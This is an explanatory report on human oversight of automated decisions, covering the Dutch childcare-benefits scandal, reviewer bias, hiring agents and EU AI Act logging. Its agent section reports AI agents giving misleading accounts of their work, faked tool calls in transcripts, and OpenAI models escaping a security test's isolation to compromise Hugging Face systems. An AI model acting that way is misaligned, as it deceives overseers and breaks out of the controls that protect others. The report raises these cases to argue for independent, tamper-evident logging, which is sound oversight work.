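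### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked high-scoring applications by hand. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the official received a name and a high score but no information about what had produced the score.

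Officials could not see the reasons for a score, so they could not discount it when a reason was bad. An official who had seen "not a Dutch citizen" among the reasons might have objected, or at least questioned the score. Without that information, officials could only search the file for problems.

Officials who searched a family's file for faults usually had a good chance of finding one, because the rules were complicated and the authority applied them harshly. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family its entire allowance for the year. Suppose, using invented figures, that one family in five has such a fault in its file, whatever its nationality. If officials check 40% of foreign families and 10% of Dutch ones, they will penalise 8% of foreign families and 2% of Dutch ones. Every finding could be correct under the rules, and the foreign families would still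 be four times as likely to lose their money.

The authority often demanded repayments of tens of thousands of euros, and many families fell into debt. In 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that the authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the authority €2.75 million. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The model caused only part of this. Many victims came under suspicion through separate investigations of childcare agencies, and the harsh penalties came from the law and from how officials and courts interpreted it. Even a perfectly neutral model would have sent families into that system. But bad scores harmed families through the manual check, which should have protected them.

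The scandal may also have changed how Dutch officials behave. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports an experiment in which 904 members of the public followed advice more readily when it fit a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants soon after the scandal, they found no such pattern. They suspect that the publicity had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, awareness can reduce discrimination, but in this case it came from a scandal that brought down the government, and nobody knows how long it lasts.

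### When discretion narrows a gap

Discretion tends to help when reviewers are less biased than the system and have information it lacks. Both conditions seem to have held in Allegheny County, where workers had the caller's account. Recruiters at Jobindex could not see a candidate's gender, and they could look for people the system had missed. In Kentucky, by contrast, the default was the same for everyone with the same score, but judges could choose to be harsher, and they did so unequally.

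Reviewers in the same job can also differ greatly in how well they override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. The better judges seemed to use relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking but unhelpful details. A court-wide average would have hidden these better judges, and giving every judge the same freedom to override would have let the other 90% do more harm than good.

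The wrongful arrests and the Dutch case show that, however accurate the reviewer is, the check must be able to contradict the system. Comparing two similar faces again, or searching for faults in a file already marked as suspicious, will mostly confirm the system's initial result. Asking where the suspect was that day can clear an innocent person, and so can checking a random sample of families alongside the flagged ones.

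In the hiring example, neither the employer nor the recruiter knows whether the recruiter is even-handed or more lenient toward group A. A good first step would be to compare the two groups' results before and after review. If the ratio falls from 0.68 to 0.66, the overrides are widening the gap, even if every applicant the recruiter reinstated deserved an interview.

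## What makes human oversight work better?

An employer whose recruiters miss most of the system's mistakes, or widen a gap between groups, can change how the recruiters work. The best-supported change is to have them judge each applicant before they see the system's answer. Explaining the answer to them has helped much less in experiments. Some other common recommendations, such as rotating staff, are based mostly on case histories and general psychology.

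### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions that a reviewer has to meet to reduce risk. The reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the case and the system to see what is wrong, and enough self-control to stay focused on the task and act on their decisions. They must also want to prevent harm. Time and competence matter through their effect on these four, so they are not separate conditions.

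Improving one condition for effective oversight does little to improve another. A recruiter who confirms 200 rejections with a click can reverse each one but knows nothing about the applicants. Spending twelve minutes on each file would give the recruiter that knowledge, but a recruiter whose bonus depends on clearing the queue would still have a reason to agree with the system.

The company that sells an AI tool may itself lack some of the knowledge needed to oversee it. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on recruitment software built on another company's language model. The software's provider may be unable to get technical details from the model's supplier, which makes it harder for the employer to oversee the software. For example, the provider can't warn recruiters that the software handles career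 breaks badly if it doesn't know this itself.

### Better judgment or just more overrides

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse review with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily they object. The usual measure of sensitivity is

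*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-change rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The recruiter who catches 40% of wrong rejections and changes 5% of right ones has a *d′* of about 1.4.

Suppose a manager tells this recruiter to override more freely. If the recruiter's sensitivity stays the same, the catch rate could rise to 64%, but the false-change rate would rise to 15%. The recruiter would make 383 correct overrides instead of 240, and 810 mistaken ones instead of 270. To catch 64% without making more mistaken overrides, the recruiter would need a *d′* of about 2.0, which takes better information, more time or more skill.

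Detecting unfairness is harder because someone first has to choose a standard of fairness, as Langer and colleagues point out. By comparing two files, a recruiter can see whether similar applicants got similar scores, but not whether two groups advance at similar rates. The instruction "watch out for bias" is therefore too vague for a recruiter to follow.

### Judging before seeing the score

In this design, the recruiter reads the CV and records a decision before seeing the system's label, so the label can't anchor that decision. Comparing the decisions recorded before and after the recruiter sees the label also shows how often it changed the recruiter's mind, which an ordinary override rate can't show.

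Designs that withhold the system's answer, or make people commit to their own first, reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, according to a research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots. That finding comes from one-off decisions. One exception is a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three designs meant to make people think harder all failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, and did especially badly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. One possible reason is that reviewers can't check whether a patient will become violent, so thinking longer gives them little new evidence.

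*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective of these designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. The designs would also use up much of the time an employer bought the system to save, since a recruiter has to read a file properly to judge it without the system's help. The employer could keep most of the saving by using the design only for borderline applicants and a random share of the rest.

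### Explanations and confidence scores

The most direct evidence from hiring is in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024), which reports five online experiments with 1,403 students and human-resources employees. Each participant judged 16 CVs for a management job at a car company, half of them from suitable applicants. Most participants received advice on each CV, and a quarter of the advice was wrong. In three of the experiments, some also saw an explanation, either as highlighted words in the CV or as bars showing how well the applicant met each criterion.

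In those three experiments, participants judged 77–78% of CVs correctly when the advice was right and 61–63% when it was wrong. Participants without advice got 71–73% right. Explanations barely changed overall accuracy, which was about 74% with them and 73% without, and they did not stop people from following wrong advice.

Because each decision was a yes or no, it follows from these figures that participants overruled about 62% of the wrong advice (the catch rate) and about 23% of the right advice (the false-change rate). Someone who always followed the advice would have been right 75% of the time, slightly more often than the participants were.

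Explanations can even make over-reliance worse, because a plausible reason can make a wrong answer look already checked. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an experiment with 220 clinicians. They chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

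Explanations can improve human oversight when they make the AI's answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A recruiter can check "no job listed from 2019 to 2024" against the CV in seconds, but has no way to check "cultural fit: 40%".

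Confidence scores have had inconsistent results. They are easy to add and can in principle show reviewers which cases to check most closely, but in the knee-scan experiment, low-confidence diagnoses misled clinicians most often.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

A system can use its confidence to decide which cases need a person, instead of displaying it. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system proceeds alone if the set holds one answer, and a person picks from the set if it holds several. For some tasks, people were more accurate when they chose from such a set than when they could choose any answer.

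The amount of review this saves depends heavily on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. An employer that compares products only on accuracy would miss this difference in staffing needs.

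The method does not help applicants whom the system rejects confidently but wrongly. A tool that misreads a date on a CV will probably be just as confident as one that reads it correctly. The 95% guarantee is also an average across all applicants, so in the hiring example, where 70% of applicants belong to group A, the system could meet it while leaving out the right answer for 3% of group A and nearly 10% of group B.

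### Staffing the review of 6,000 rejections

Reading all 6,000 rejections at 12 minutes a file takes 1,200 hours a year, or about two-thirds of a full-time job. At one minute a file, it takes 100 hours. The employer could instead read one file in ten properly, at 12 minutes each, in 120 hours.

| Plan | Hours a year | Wrong rejections a reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Every file for 12 minutes | 1,200 | 600 |
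| Every file for one minute | 100 | 600, very briefly |
| A random tenth for 12 minutes | 120 | About 60 |
| The riskiest tenth for 12 minutes | 120 | 300, if the risk ranking finds half of them |

Reviewing a random sample of decisions measures errors well but leaves many uncorrected. Carefully reading 600 random files would estimate the system's error rate to within two or three percentage points, but about 540 wrongly rejected applicants would get no review. The EDPS adds that reviewers usually examine a sample after the decisions have taken effect, and that a sample can miss errors concentrated in a small group.

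Reviewers can find far more of the mistakes they are looking for when they choose which decisions to check by risk. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) scores each person twice, the second time with protected traits and their close stand-ins changed to those of the favoured group. Reviewers start with the people whose scores change most. Reviewing 5% of decisions this way found 55% of the people who had missed out on a favourable result because of those traits, compared with 6% when reviewers selected cases by group membership.

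That result comes from public income and criminal-justice data, not from job applications. It is also inflated, because Barach uses the same rescoring to define who was harmed and to rank them. The method can't find bias that works through an unlisted proxy, such as a hobby or a postcode, and it doesn't check for ordinary mistakes such as misread dates.

A risk-based sample needs some random files alongside it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated errors in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, and compared reviewing only the cases that AI flagged with a combined approach that also gave unflagged cases ordinary review. When the AI detected relatively few errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the programme's target with flags alone and 25 with the combined approach. The combined approach still did better when the AI found every error it was capable of finding, with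 27 jurisdictions reaching the target compared with 21, because the AI could not detect some kinds of error.

### Planted errors

Airport security staff see fictional threats among the real X-ray images at unpredictable times, and find out immediately whether they caught them. An employer could test its reviewers the same way, using invented applicants whom the system appears to have wrongly rejected. This keeps reviewers alert when real mistakes are rare. It also lets the employer measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, which it can't do with real files alone. Clinical laboratories already have to analyse samples whose results the tester knows but does not disclose, or face sanctions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites this requirement in proposing similar tests for people who review AI agents.

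The share of planted errors that reviewers catch depends on how difficult the errors are to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and disputed 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the ratings that were wrong by two points and 55% of those wrong by four. An employer could therefore inflate its reviewers' catch rate by planting only obvious errors.

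Reviewing a hundred planted files a year, or about two a week, would take 20 hours at 12 minutes each. If the recruiter caught 40 of them, the true catch rate would probably lie between 30% and 50%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who just clicks "confirm", but not to rank two careful reviewers. The employer also has to remove the invented applicants before they distort its hiring statistics.

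### A second reviewer

Suppose two recruiters each catch 40% of the wrong rejections and mistakenly change 5% of the right ones. If they work independently and either can reverse a rejection, together they catch 64% of the wrong rejections and make about 527 mistaken changes. That is fewer than the 810 mistaken changes one recruiter made when overriding more freely to reach the same catch rate, but it takes twice the hours.

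Real pairs will probably do worse than this, because the mistakes that one recruiter finds hard to spot are usually hard for the other too. The EDPS distinguishes reviewers who work one after the other from reviewers who work in parallel without seeing each other's answers. When they work in sequence, the later reviewer has time to reflect on the earlier decision but may anchor on it, a risk that parallel review avoids.

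Two reviewers can each assume that the other is checking carefully. Gaube and colleagues found this risk between the two designated overseers in a hiring case they worked through, and they recommended clearer roles. For instance, one recruiter could check the facts on the CV while the other judged whether the applicant met the requirements.

### Rotation and limits on workload

Reviewers who only watch for rare errors become bored or tired, and then lose the self-control that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend compulsory breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Breaks and rotation don't rely on reviewers to notice their own fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues draw these proposals from earlier research and do not test how much they would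 increase the share of errors that reviewers catch.

Rotation also costs an employer some expertise, since a replacement may not know the local facts that explain a gap in a CV.

Trying to check every AI output can demoralise reviewers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or the system's known weaknesses. The workshops were few and did not measure which approach caught more errors, but they suggest that reviewers need a plan for what to check as well as a caseload limit.

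### Protection for staff who override

The EDPS reports that local managers at some Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited staff from changing the computer's profiles because the managers feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), a computer compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but targets rewarded them for volume, and many notices went out without a proper check.

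Paperwork is a smaller obstacle. Sterz and colleagues warn that if recruiters must write a report when they override the system but not when they agree with it, some will agree because they can't think of a good enough explanation for overriding it. The employer could instead ask for a short reason in both cases, or for a random selection of decisions. It could also stop setting targets for the number of files cleared, and give the review to someone who does not benefit from a quick approval.

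Even without targets, a manager whose job is to invite only the strongest applicants may think that correcting unfairness conflicts with that job, especially if it means inviting people with lower scores.

Most of the evidence here comes from failures, so it shows that pressure on reviewers can defeat oversight, but not how much protecting them would improve it. Protecting reviewers who override the system also protects bad overrides, like those that widened the racial gap in Kentucky's bail decisions. An employer should therefore avoid punishing recruiters for individual disagreements with the system, but still compare each recruiter's overrides across demographic groups.

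### A stop control and something to fall back on

A stop control is useful when a fault affects many cases at once, such as when an update causes the system to misread dates, because overriding decisions one by one would be too slow. The control can also apply to only part of a system's use. For example, a hospital could suspend a diagnostic tool for one group of patients and keep using it for the rest.

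Stopping the hiring system for two weeks would leave about 385 applications without a score. Screening them by hand at 12 minutes each would take about 77 hours, or one recruiter's full working time for those two weeks. An employer without a recruiter to spare will be tempted to leave a faulty system running. Employers also need to decide in advance who may stop the system, what evidence is enough to stop it, and what happens to rejections already sent.

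Most of the evidence about emergency handovers comes from vehicles and aircraft, and it is discouraging. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. A recruiter has much more time to respond than a driver, but may still have trouble taking over a job they have not done unaided for a year.

### When the system is an agent

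An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps and chooses its own searches, messages and tools. Its reviewer has to check a series of steps rather than a single score. If each step has a 2% chance of error and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 18% over ten steps and 64% over fifty. Long runs are not yet the norm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened.

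One approval can cover decisions the reviewer never saw. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a fictional search for a senior engineer. The agent first turns the employer's request into criteria, and may turn a preference into a strict requirement without saying so. It then searches for candidates, and may treat missing information about someone's right to work as a "no". Finally, it shows the recruiter a shortlist with draft messages. A recruiter who approves the messages has also approved the exclusions, and reviewing the shortlist carefully won't recover a qualified person who was left off it.

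The review calls this failure "decorative approval". To avoid it, a recruiter would approve the criteria before the search begins. Before the agent contacts anyone, the recruiter would also see the pool of candidates, the filters, the evidence for each judgment and what remains uncertain. Nobody has yet validated these design proposals in a working system. The review also found no study establishing that a system can safely make final employment decisions.

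Asking for approval at every step would not solve the problem. An agent that asked for approval at ten steps for each of 10,000 applicants a year would send 100,000 requests, nearly one for every minute of a full-time job. People who face constant requests stop reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They propose limiting what an agent may do without permission, so that it asks only about consequential actions, and grouping related actions so that the reviewer sees all the changes together. In recruitment, the obvious times to ask are before the agent finalizes the criteria, rejects anyone or sends a message.

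Reviewers of agents also rely on shortcuts. Experienced programmers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, though an agent can depart from its plan or give a misleading account of its work. Reviewers therefore need to check some of the agent's summaries against the raw record of its steps. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that developers will train agents on users' approvals, which could teach agents to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. This feedback loop is plausible, but they raise it only as a possibility and do not measure it.

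### Losing the skill to check

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". The more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator must still step in when the machine fails. A recruiter who only confirms or overrides scores may forget how to judge a CV without a score, and a new recruiter may never learn. Gaube and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies as evidence that expertise can erode even in safety-critical work.

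People may adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that the two differ because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. Losing some skills may matter little if nobody needs them any longer, such as sorting paper files. But a recruiter still needs to be able to recognise a good applicant in order to oversee a hiring system.

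The standard remedy is regular practice without the system. Screening a random 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants unaided would take recruiters 200 hours a year. It would also give the employer a continuing comparison of its recruiters and its system, which few employers have. However, unaided recruiters may judge those 1,000 applicants less accurately or less fairly than the system would.

### Signs that a review is nominal

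Mitchell and colleagues suggest several signs that reviewers have stopped paying attention. Each of them can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | Reviewers have become faster with practice |
| Complicated files take no longer than simple ones | The screen presents the evidence well |
| Reviewers disagree less each month | The system has improved |
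| Reviewers stop asking for more information, even when a lot is at stake | The file already contains what they need |
| Planted errors get through | The planted errors were unusually hard |

Several signs together are much stronger evidence of a problem than one alone. If reviews have fallen from five minutes to twenty seconds, nobody opens the CVs and reviewers miss most planted errors, the employer does not have a working safeguard. A written oversight policy would not reveal any of this. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between simple checklists that may not work and resource-intensive tests of real reviewers.

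Reviewers can also fake most of these signs. A recruiter who knows that the employer measures reading time can leave a file open without reading it. Others may use AI to do the review for them. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, cites a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Monitoring reviewers this closely is also workplace surveillance. If managers use the data to judge individual performance, recruiters will have one more reason to do whatever makes their figures look best.

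## What should a log record, and how is it kept trustworthy?

An employer can spot falling review times and unopened CVs only if the system records what reviewers saw and did. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but it mostly leaves providers to choose which ones. A log that could help a wrongly rejected applicant needs about a dozen fields, and the employer has to keep it where nobody can change it unnoticed.

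### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 requires records that make the system traceable throughout its lifetime, to a degree that suits its purpose. According to Finn, the logs have three purposes: detecting emerging risks or significant modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Suppose an update makes the hiring tool misread dates more often. If the tool records the facts it takes from each CV, the employer can see a jump in five-year career gaps that week. If several customers share their logs, the provider can see the same jump across them.

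The article doesn't require a hiring tool to record the score, the threshold or the reviewer's name, and it doesn't mention tampering. A provider could argue that error messages and monthly totals are enough to serve the three purposes. That argument looks weak for a tool that ranks people one at a time, but no regulator is likely to test it before the duties begin in December 2027.

Only remote biometric identification systems have a list of minimum log contents. They must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The later detectives in the case of Kimberlee Williams, the Oklahoma grandmother, could have learned from such a record that her name came from software, if anyone had passed it on. The list requires input to be recorded only when a search produces a match, so it won't help anyone count the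 searches that missed the right person.

Some papers on compliance treat a general list of logging features as part of the Act. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists a system ID, timestamp, input reference, output, operator ID and risk flags as mandatory fields for high-risk systems. These fields are sensible, but Article 12 doesn't require them for a hiring tool. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes tamper-evident logs and version records in its compliance checks, which are based on ISO standards and an audit manual. An employer that wants any of these features should require them in the contract.

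### The technical standards in December 2026

Providers will look for the missing detail in technical standards, which are voluntary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, submits its reference for publication in the EU's Official Journal. Once the reference is published, a provider that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators presume it meets the matching legal requirement.

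Two standards on logging are in development. One is international, ISO/IEC 24970, and its draft is available as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The other is European, specific to the AI Act, and forms the first part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, whose other parts cover transparency and human oversight. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European logging standard had gone out for comment. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed ISO/IEC 24970 and all three European parts as under development. The German comment period for the human oversight part ran until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

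CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of the last quarter of 2026, but CEN's catalogue now gives May and June 2027 for the two logging standards. That leaves about six months for the Commission's review before the Act's duties begin. The first standard to complete the process concerns quality management, and the Commission announced its reference on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports. A provider that follows the logging drafts today therefore gets good advice, but is not legally presumed to comply with the Act.

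Under the ISO/IEC draft, a log entry can contain a timestamp, the source of the entry, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. Entries are triggered by ordinary operation, automated monitoring (for bias or model drift, for example) and human oversight, so an override can be logged like any other event. The provider chooses which events to log according to risk and must justify the choice in the technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running.

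According to Finn's summary, much of the required information concerns technical errors, including error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. This information is more useful for investigating a crash than a wrong rejection. When the hiring tool misreads a date, it still produces a score on time and without an error message, so a log that recorded only errors would contain nothing about the applicant.

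CEN's European draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A tool can meet both conditions and still reject a qualified applicant, and the definition does not require a reconstruction for applicants.

Other definitions in the draft are more useful to applicants. An "event" includes an expected change that did not happen, so a provider could log that an expected review was not carried out. "Harm" includes interference with a person's fundamental rights even if the person is unaware of it, as applicants are of most discrimination by a hiring tool.

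### One rejected applicant, field by field

Recruitment software usually works in stages. In the pipeline Punzi and colleagues describe, the software extracts facts from a CV, converts them into numbers, scores the applicant and draws up a shortlist. A person then makes the final decision. The log entry below is for the applicant whose employment dates the system misread at the first stage. All the details are invented.

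| Field | Entry | Question it answers | What the employer loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of scoring | 14 March 2028, 09:12:07 UTC | When did the system score the applicant? | The link between the score and that week's software update |
| Case number | 2028-04417 | Whose application was it? | The connection between this entry and later ones |
| Versions | Screening tool 3.2.1, CV reader 1.9, scoring model 7 | Which software produced the result? | A way to find others whom the same version handled |
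| Settings | Supervisor profile; advance at 55 or more | What rule turned the score into a recommendation? | The meaning of the score |
| Input | Link to the stored CV, with its hash | What did the applicant submit? | A way to tell a system error from a mistake on the CV |
| Extracted facts | "No job listed, 2019–2024" | What did the system take from the CV? | The stage at which the error occurred |
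| Output | 41, "reject", main factor: career gap | What did the system recommend, and why? | Any way to count overrides |
| Shown to reviewer | Score and label; CV not opened | What evidence did the reviewer have? | The difference between a review and a click |
| Time on screen | 16 March 2028, 10:31:02 to 10:31:11 UTC | How long could the reviewer have looked? | The difference between nine seconds and nine minutes |
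| Decision | Reviewer R-07 confirmed the rejection | Who decided, and what? | The name of the person to ask |
| Reason | "Agree with recommendation" | How did the reviewer justify it? | Anything specific for the applicant to challenge |
| Later correction | 2 May 2028: dates corrected, new score 68, invited to interview | Did anyone fix the mistake? | Evidence that the first result was wrong |

A provider might easily leave the extracted facts out of the log, because they are an intermediate step that no user sees. An investigator who has only a CV showing continuous employment and a score of 41 cannot tell whether the system misread the dates, undervalued the applicant's last employer or applied the wrong job profile. The extracted facts would show that it misread the dates.

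Settings also tend to go unrecorded, since the employer can change them without an update from the provider. If the employer raised the threshold from 50 to 55 in February, an applicant with a score of 52 would have advanced in January but not in March, even though the software version was the same in both months.

The correction belongs in a new entry that refers to the old one. If someone overwrote "reject" with "invite", the applicant would still get the interview, but the employer would lose its evidence of the mistake and underestimate the tool's error rate.

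An entry like this would expose a recruiter who confirms rejections 200 at a time, because the log would show 200 decisions with the same time and no CVs opened, but it wouldn't expose a recruiter who opens each file without reading it. The reason field is also limited, because it records what the reviewer chose to write, which may not be why they made the decision.

Driouich and colleagues also consider it a defect for a system to log only a sample of its decisions. If the system logged one decision in ten, there would be a 90% chance that this applicant had no entry.

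### Making changes visible

A manager who hears of a complaint might want to edit the log entry to make the rejection look better justified. The basic defence is append-only storage, in which the software can add entries but has no command for changing or deleting them. An administrator with access to the underlying disk may still be able to get around this, so many systems also use hashes.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. If anyone changes the data, the fingerprint no longer matches. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before, so a change to an old entry affects every later fingerprint. For a toy version on paper, you can multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the applicant's score, divide by 97 and keep the remainder as the new fingerprint. The first entry uses 0 as its previous fingerprint.

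| Entry | Score | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes the first score to 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 7 × 0 + 41 = 41 | 41 | 31 |
| 2 | 58 | 7 × 41 + 58 = 345 | 54 | 81 |
| 3 | 37 | 7 × 54 + 37 = 415 | 27 | 22 |

Anyone who wrote down the last fingerprint, 27, can now tell that something earlier has changed. But a forger could easily cheat this toy example by also changing the second score to 31, which would give 54 and then 27 again. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce much longer fingerprints and are designed to make it infeasible to find a second set of data with the same fingerprint.

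Even a real chain gives little protection if the employer holds the only copy, because whoever changes an entry can recalculate every later fingerprint. The employer therefore needs to send the latest fingerprint somewhere it doesn't control. A nightly email to an outside auditor would be enough and would reveal nothing about the applicants.

Access control limits who can read, add or delete entries. Recruiters and their managers should not be able to edit the log, since it records their own work, and ideally neither should the team that answers complaints. If a small employer has only one person running all its computers, the provider could host the log instead. But the provider has its own reasons to hide a faulty update, so an outside copy of the fingerprints is useful in that case too.

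Timestamps can also be misleading if they come from different clocks. For example, the server might record when the score appeared on R-07's screen, while R-07's laptop records the click. If the laptop runs two minutes fast, a nine-second review is logged as two minutes and nine seconds, and if it runs two minutes slow, the click is logged before the score appeared. Using one clock for both events avoids the problem. The ISO/IEC draft requires the provider to explain and justify the accuracy of its timestamps, and recommends that each timestamp include the time zone or that the system offer another way to determine it.

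### An unaltered record of a mistake

The entry "No job listed, 2019–2024" would pass all of these checks, although it is false. The hash shows that the system recorded those words in March and that nobody has changed them since. That helps the investigator, who needs the misreading exactly as it was, but it doesn't show whether the applicant had a job in those years.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, make the same point about digital signatures. A valid signature shows that a particular signer produced the record and that it has not changed, but not that the record includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true. It also doesn't stop anyone from deleting the record.

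Removing an entry from the middle of a chain breaks the sequence, but removing the most recent entries goes undetected unless an outside party already holds a fingerprint from one of them. The chain also can't reveal entries that the system never wrote. The employer can look for those by comparing the log with a separate count. If 10,000 people applied and the log has 9,940 case numbers, 60 applicants are missing, and someone should check whether they have anything in common.

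### Language models and agents

Logging becomes harder when the hiring tool runs on another company's language model. The model's input includes the provider's hidden instructions, the CV and any documents the software has retrieved, such as a job description or notes on earlier applicants, and each can affect the score. If the log holds only the CV and the answer, nobody can tell whether the model used an out-of-date job description.

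Language models also commonly generate text partly at random, so the same CV might score 41 on Tuesday, below the threshold, and 57 on Wednesday, above it. Running the case again ten times would give an investigator a rough idea of how often the CV falls below the threshold, but only a saved copy of the original answer shows what the model produced at the time.

The supplier may replace the model without telling anyone. Kainan and Hershman's format has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that answered, because a general product name can refer to a new dated release from one month to the next. Both fields are optional, since the software may not have this information. If the supplier changes a model but keeps the same identifier, even a full log will not show the change. An employer could guard against this by scoring the same fifty invented CVs every week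 and recording the results. A sudden shift in the scores would suggest that something on the supplier's side had changed, although random variation would also cause small shifts.

Punzi and colleagues point out that the hiring tool's provider remains responsible for complying with the Act when it builds on someone else's model. The provider is still responsible even if the supplier never reported the model's version.

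Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, want an agent's log to include the prompts, the agent's written reasoning, its replies, and each tool call with its arguments and results. The written reasoning may not reflect what determined the model's choice.

They also want every relevant session linked to the final outcome. Their example is software development, where three sessions might lead to one code change, but the link matters at least as much in hiring. An agent might change "German preferred" to "German required" on Monday and exclude an applicant on Friday. Friday's log would show that the agent applied the rule correctly. To find the mistake, an investigator has to trace the exclusion back to Monday's session, which is hard to do with thousands of unlinked transcripts.

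The agent should not be able to write or edit its own log. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the isolation of an internal security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review that found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A hiring agent has far less reason and opportunity to do anything similar, but an unintentional error in its account could mislead an investigator just as badly. One solution is to route all the agent's calls to models and tools through a proxy, a separate program that records them regardless of what the agent later reports. Kainan and Hershman describe this design but report no results from a working system.

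### From a record to a legal finding

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that a log could have all these protections, satisfy Article 12 and still be unable to support a legal finding on a yes-or-no question about a particular event. Janssen works through four such questions: whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether a human was able to intervene, whether an information barrier held, and whether delegated authority was valid when someone used it.

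Janssen argues that a record can be used to answer such a question only if it contains two kinds of information. The first is labels that connect events to legal categories, such as a mark that a file holds protected health data. The second is the relation the answer depends on, for instance that a score drew on that file, or that a permission had not expired.

The rejected applicant's log entry doesn't establish whether a human was able to intervene. It shows that R-07 had the score on screen for nine seconds and confirmed the rejection, but not whether R-07 had permission to reverse it or whether the system had already emailed the applicant. Adding two fields to the existing twelve would settle the question: the reviewer's permissions at that moment and the time the rejection took effect.

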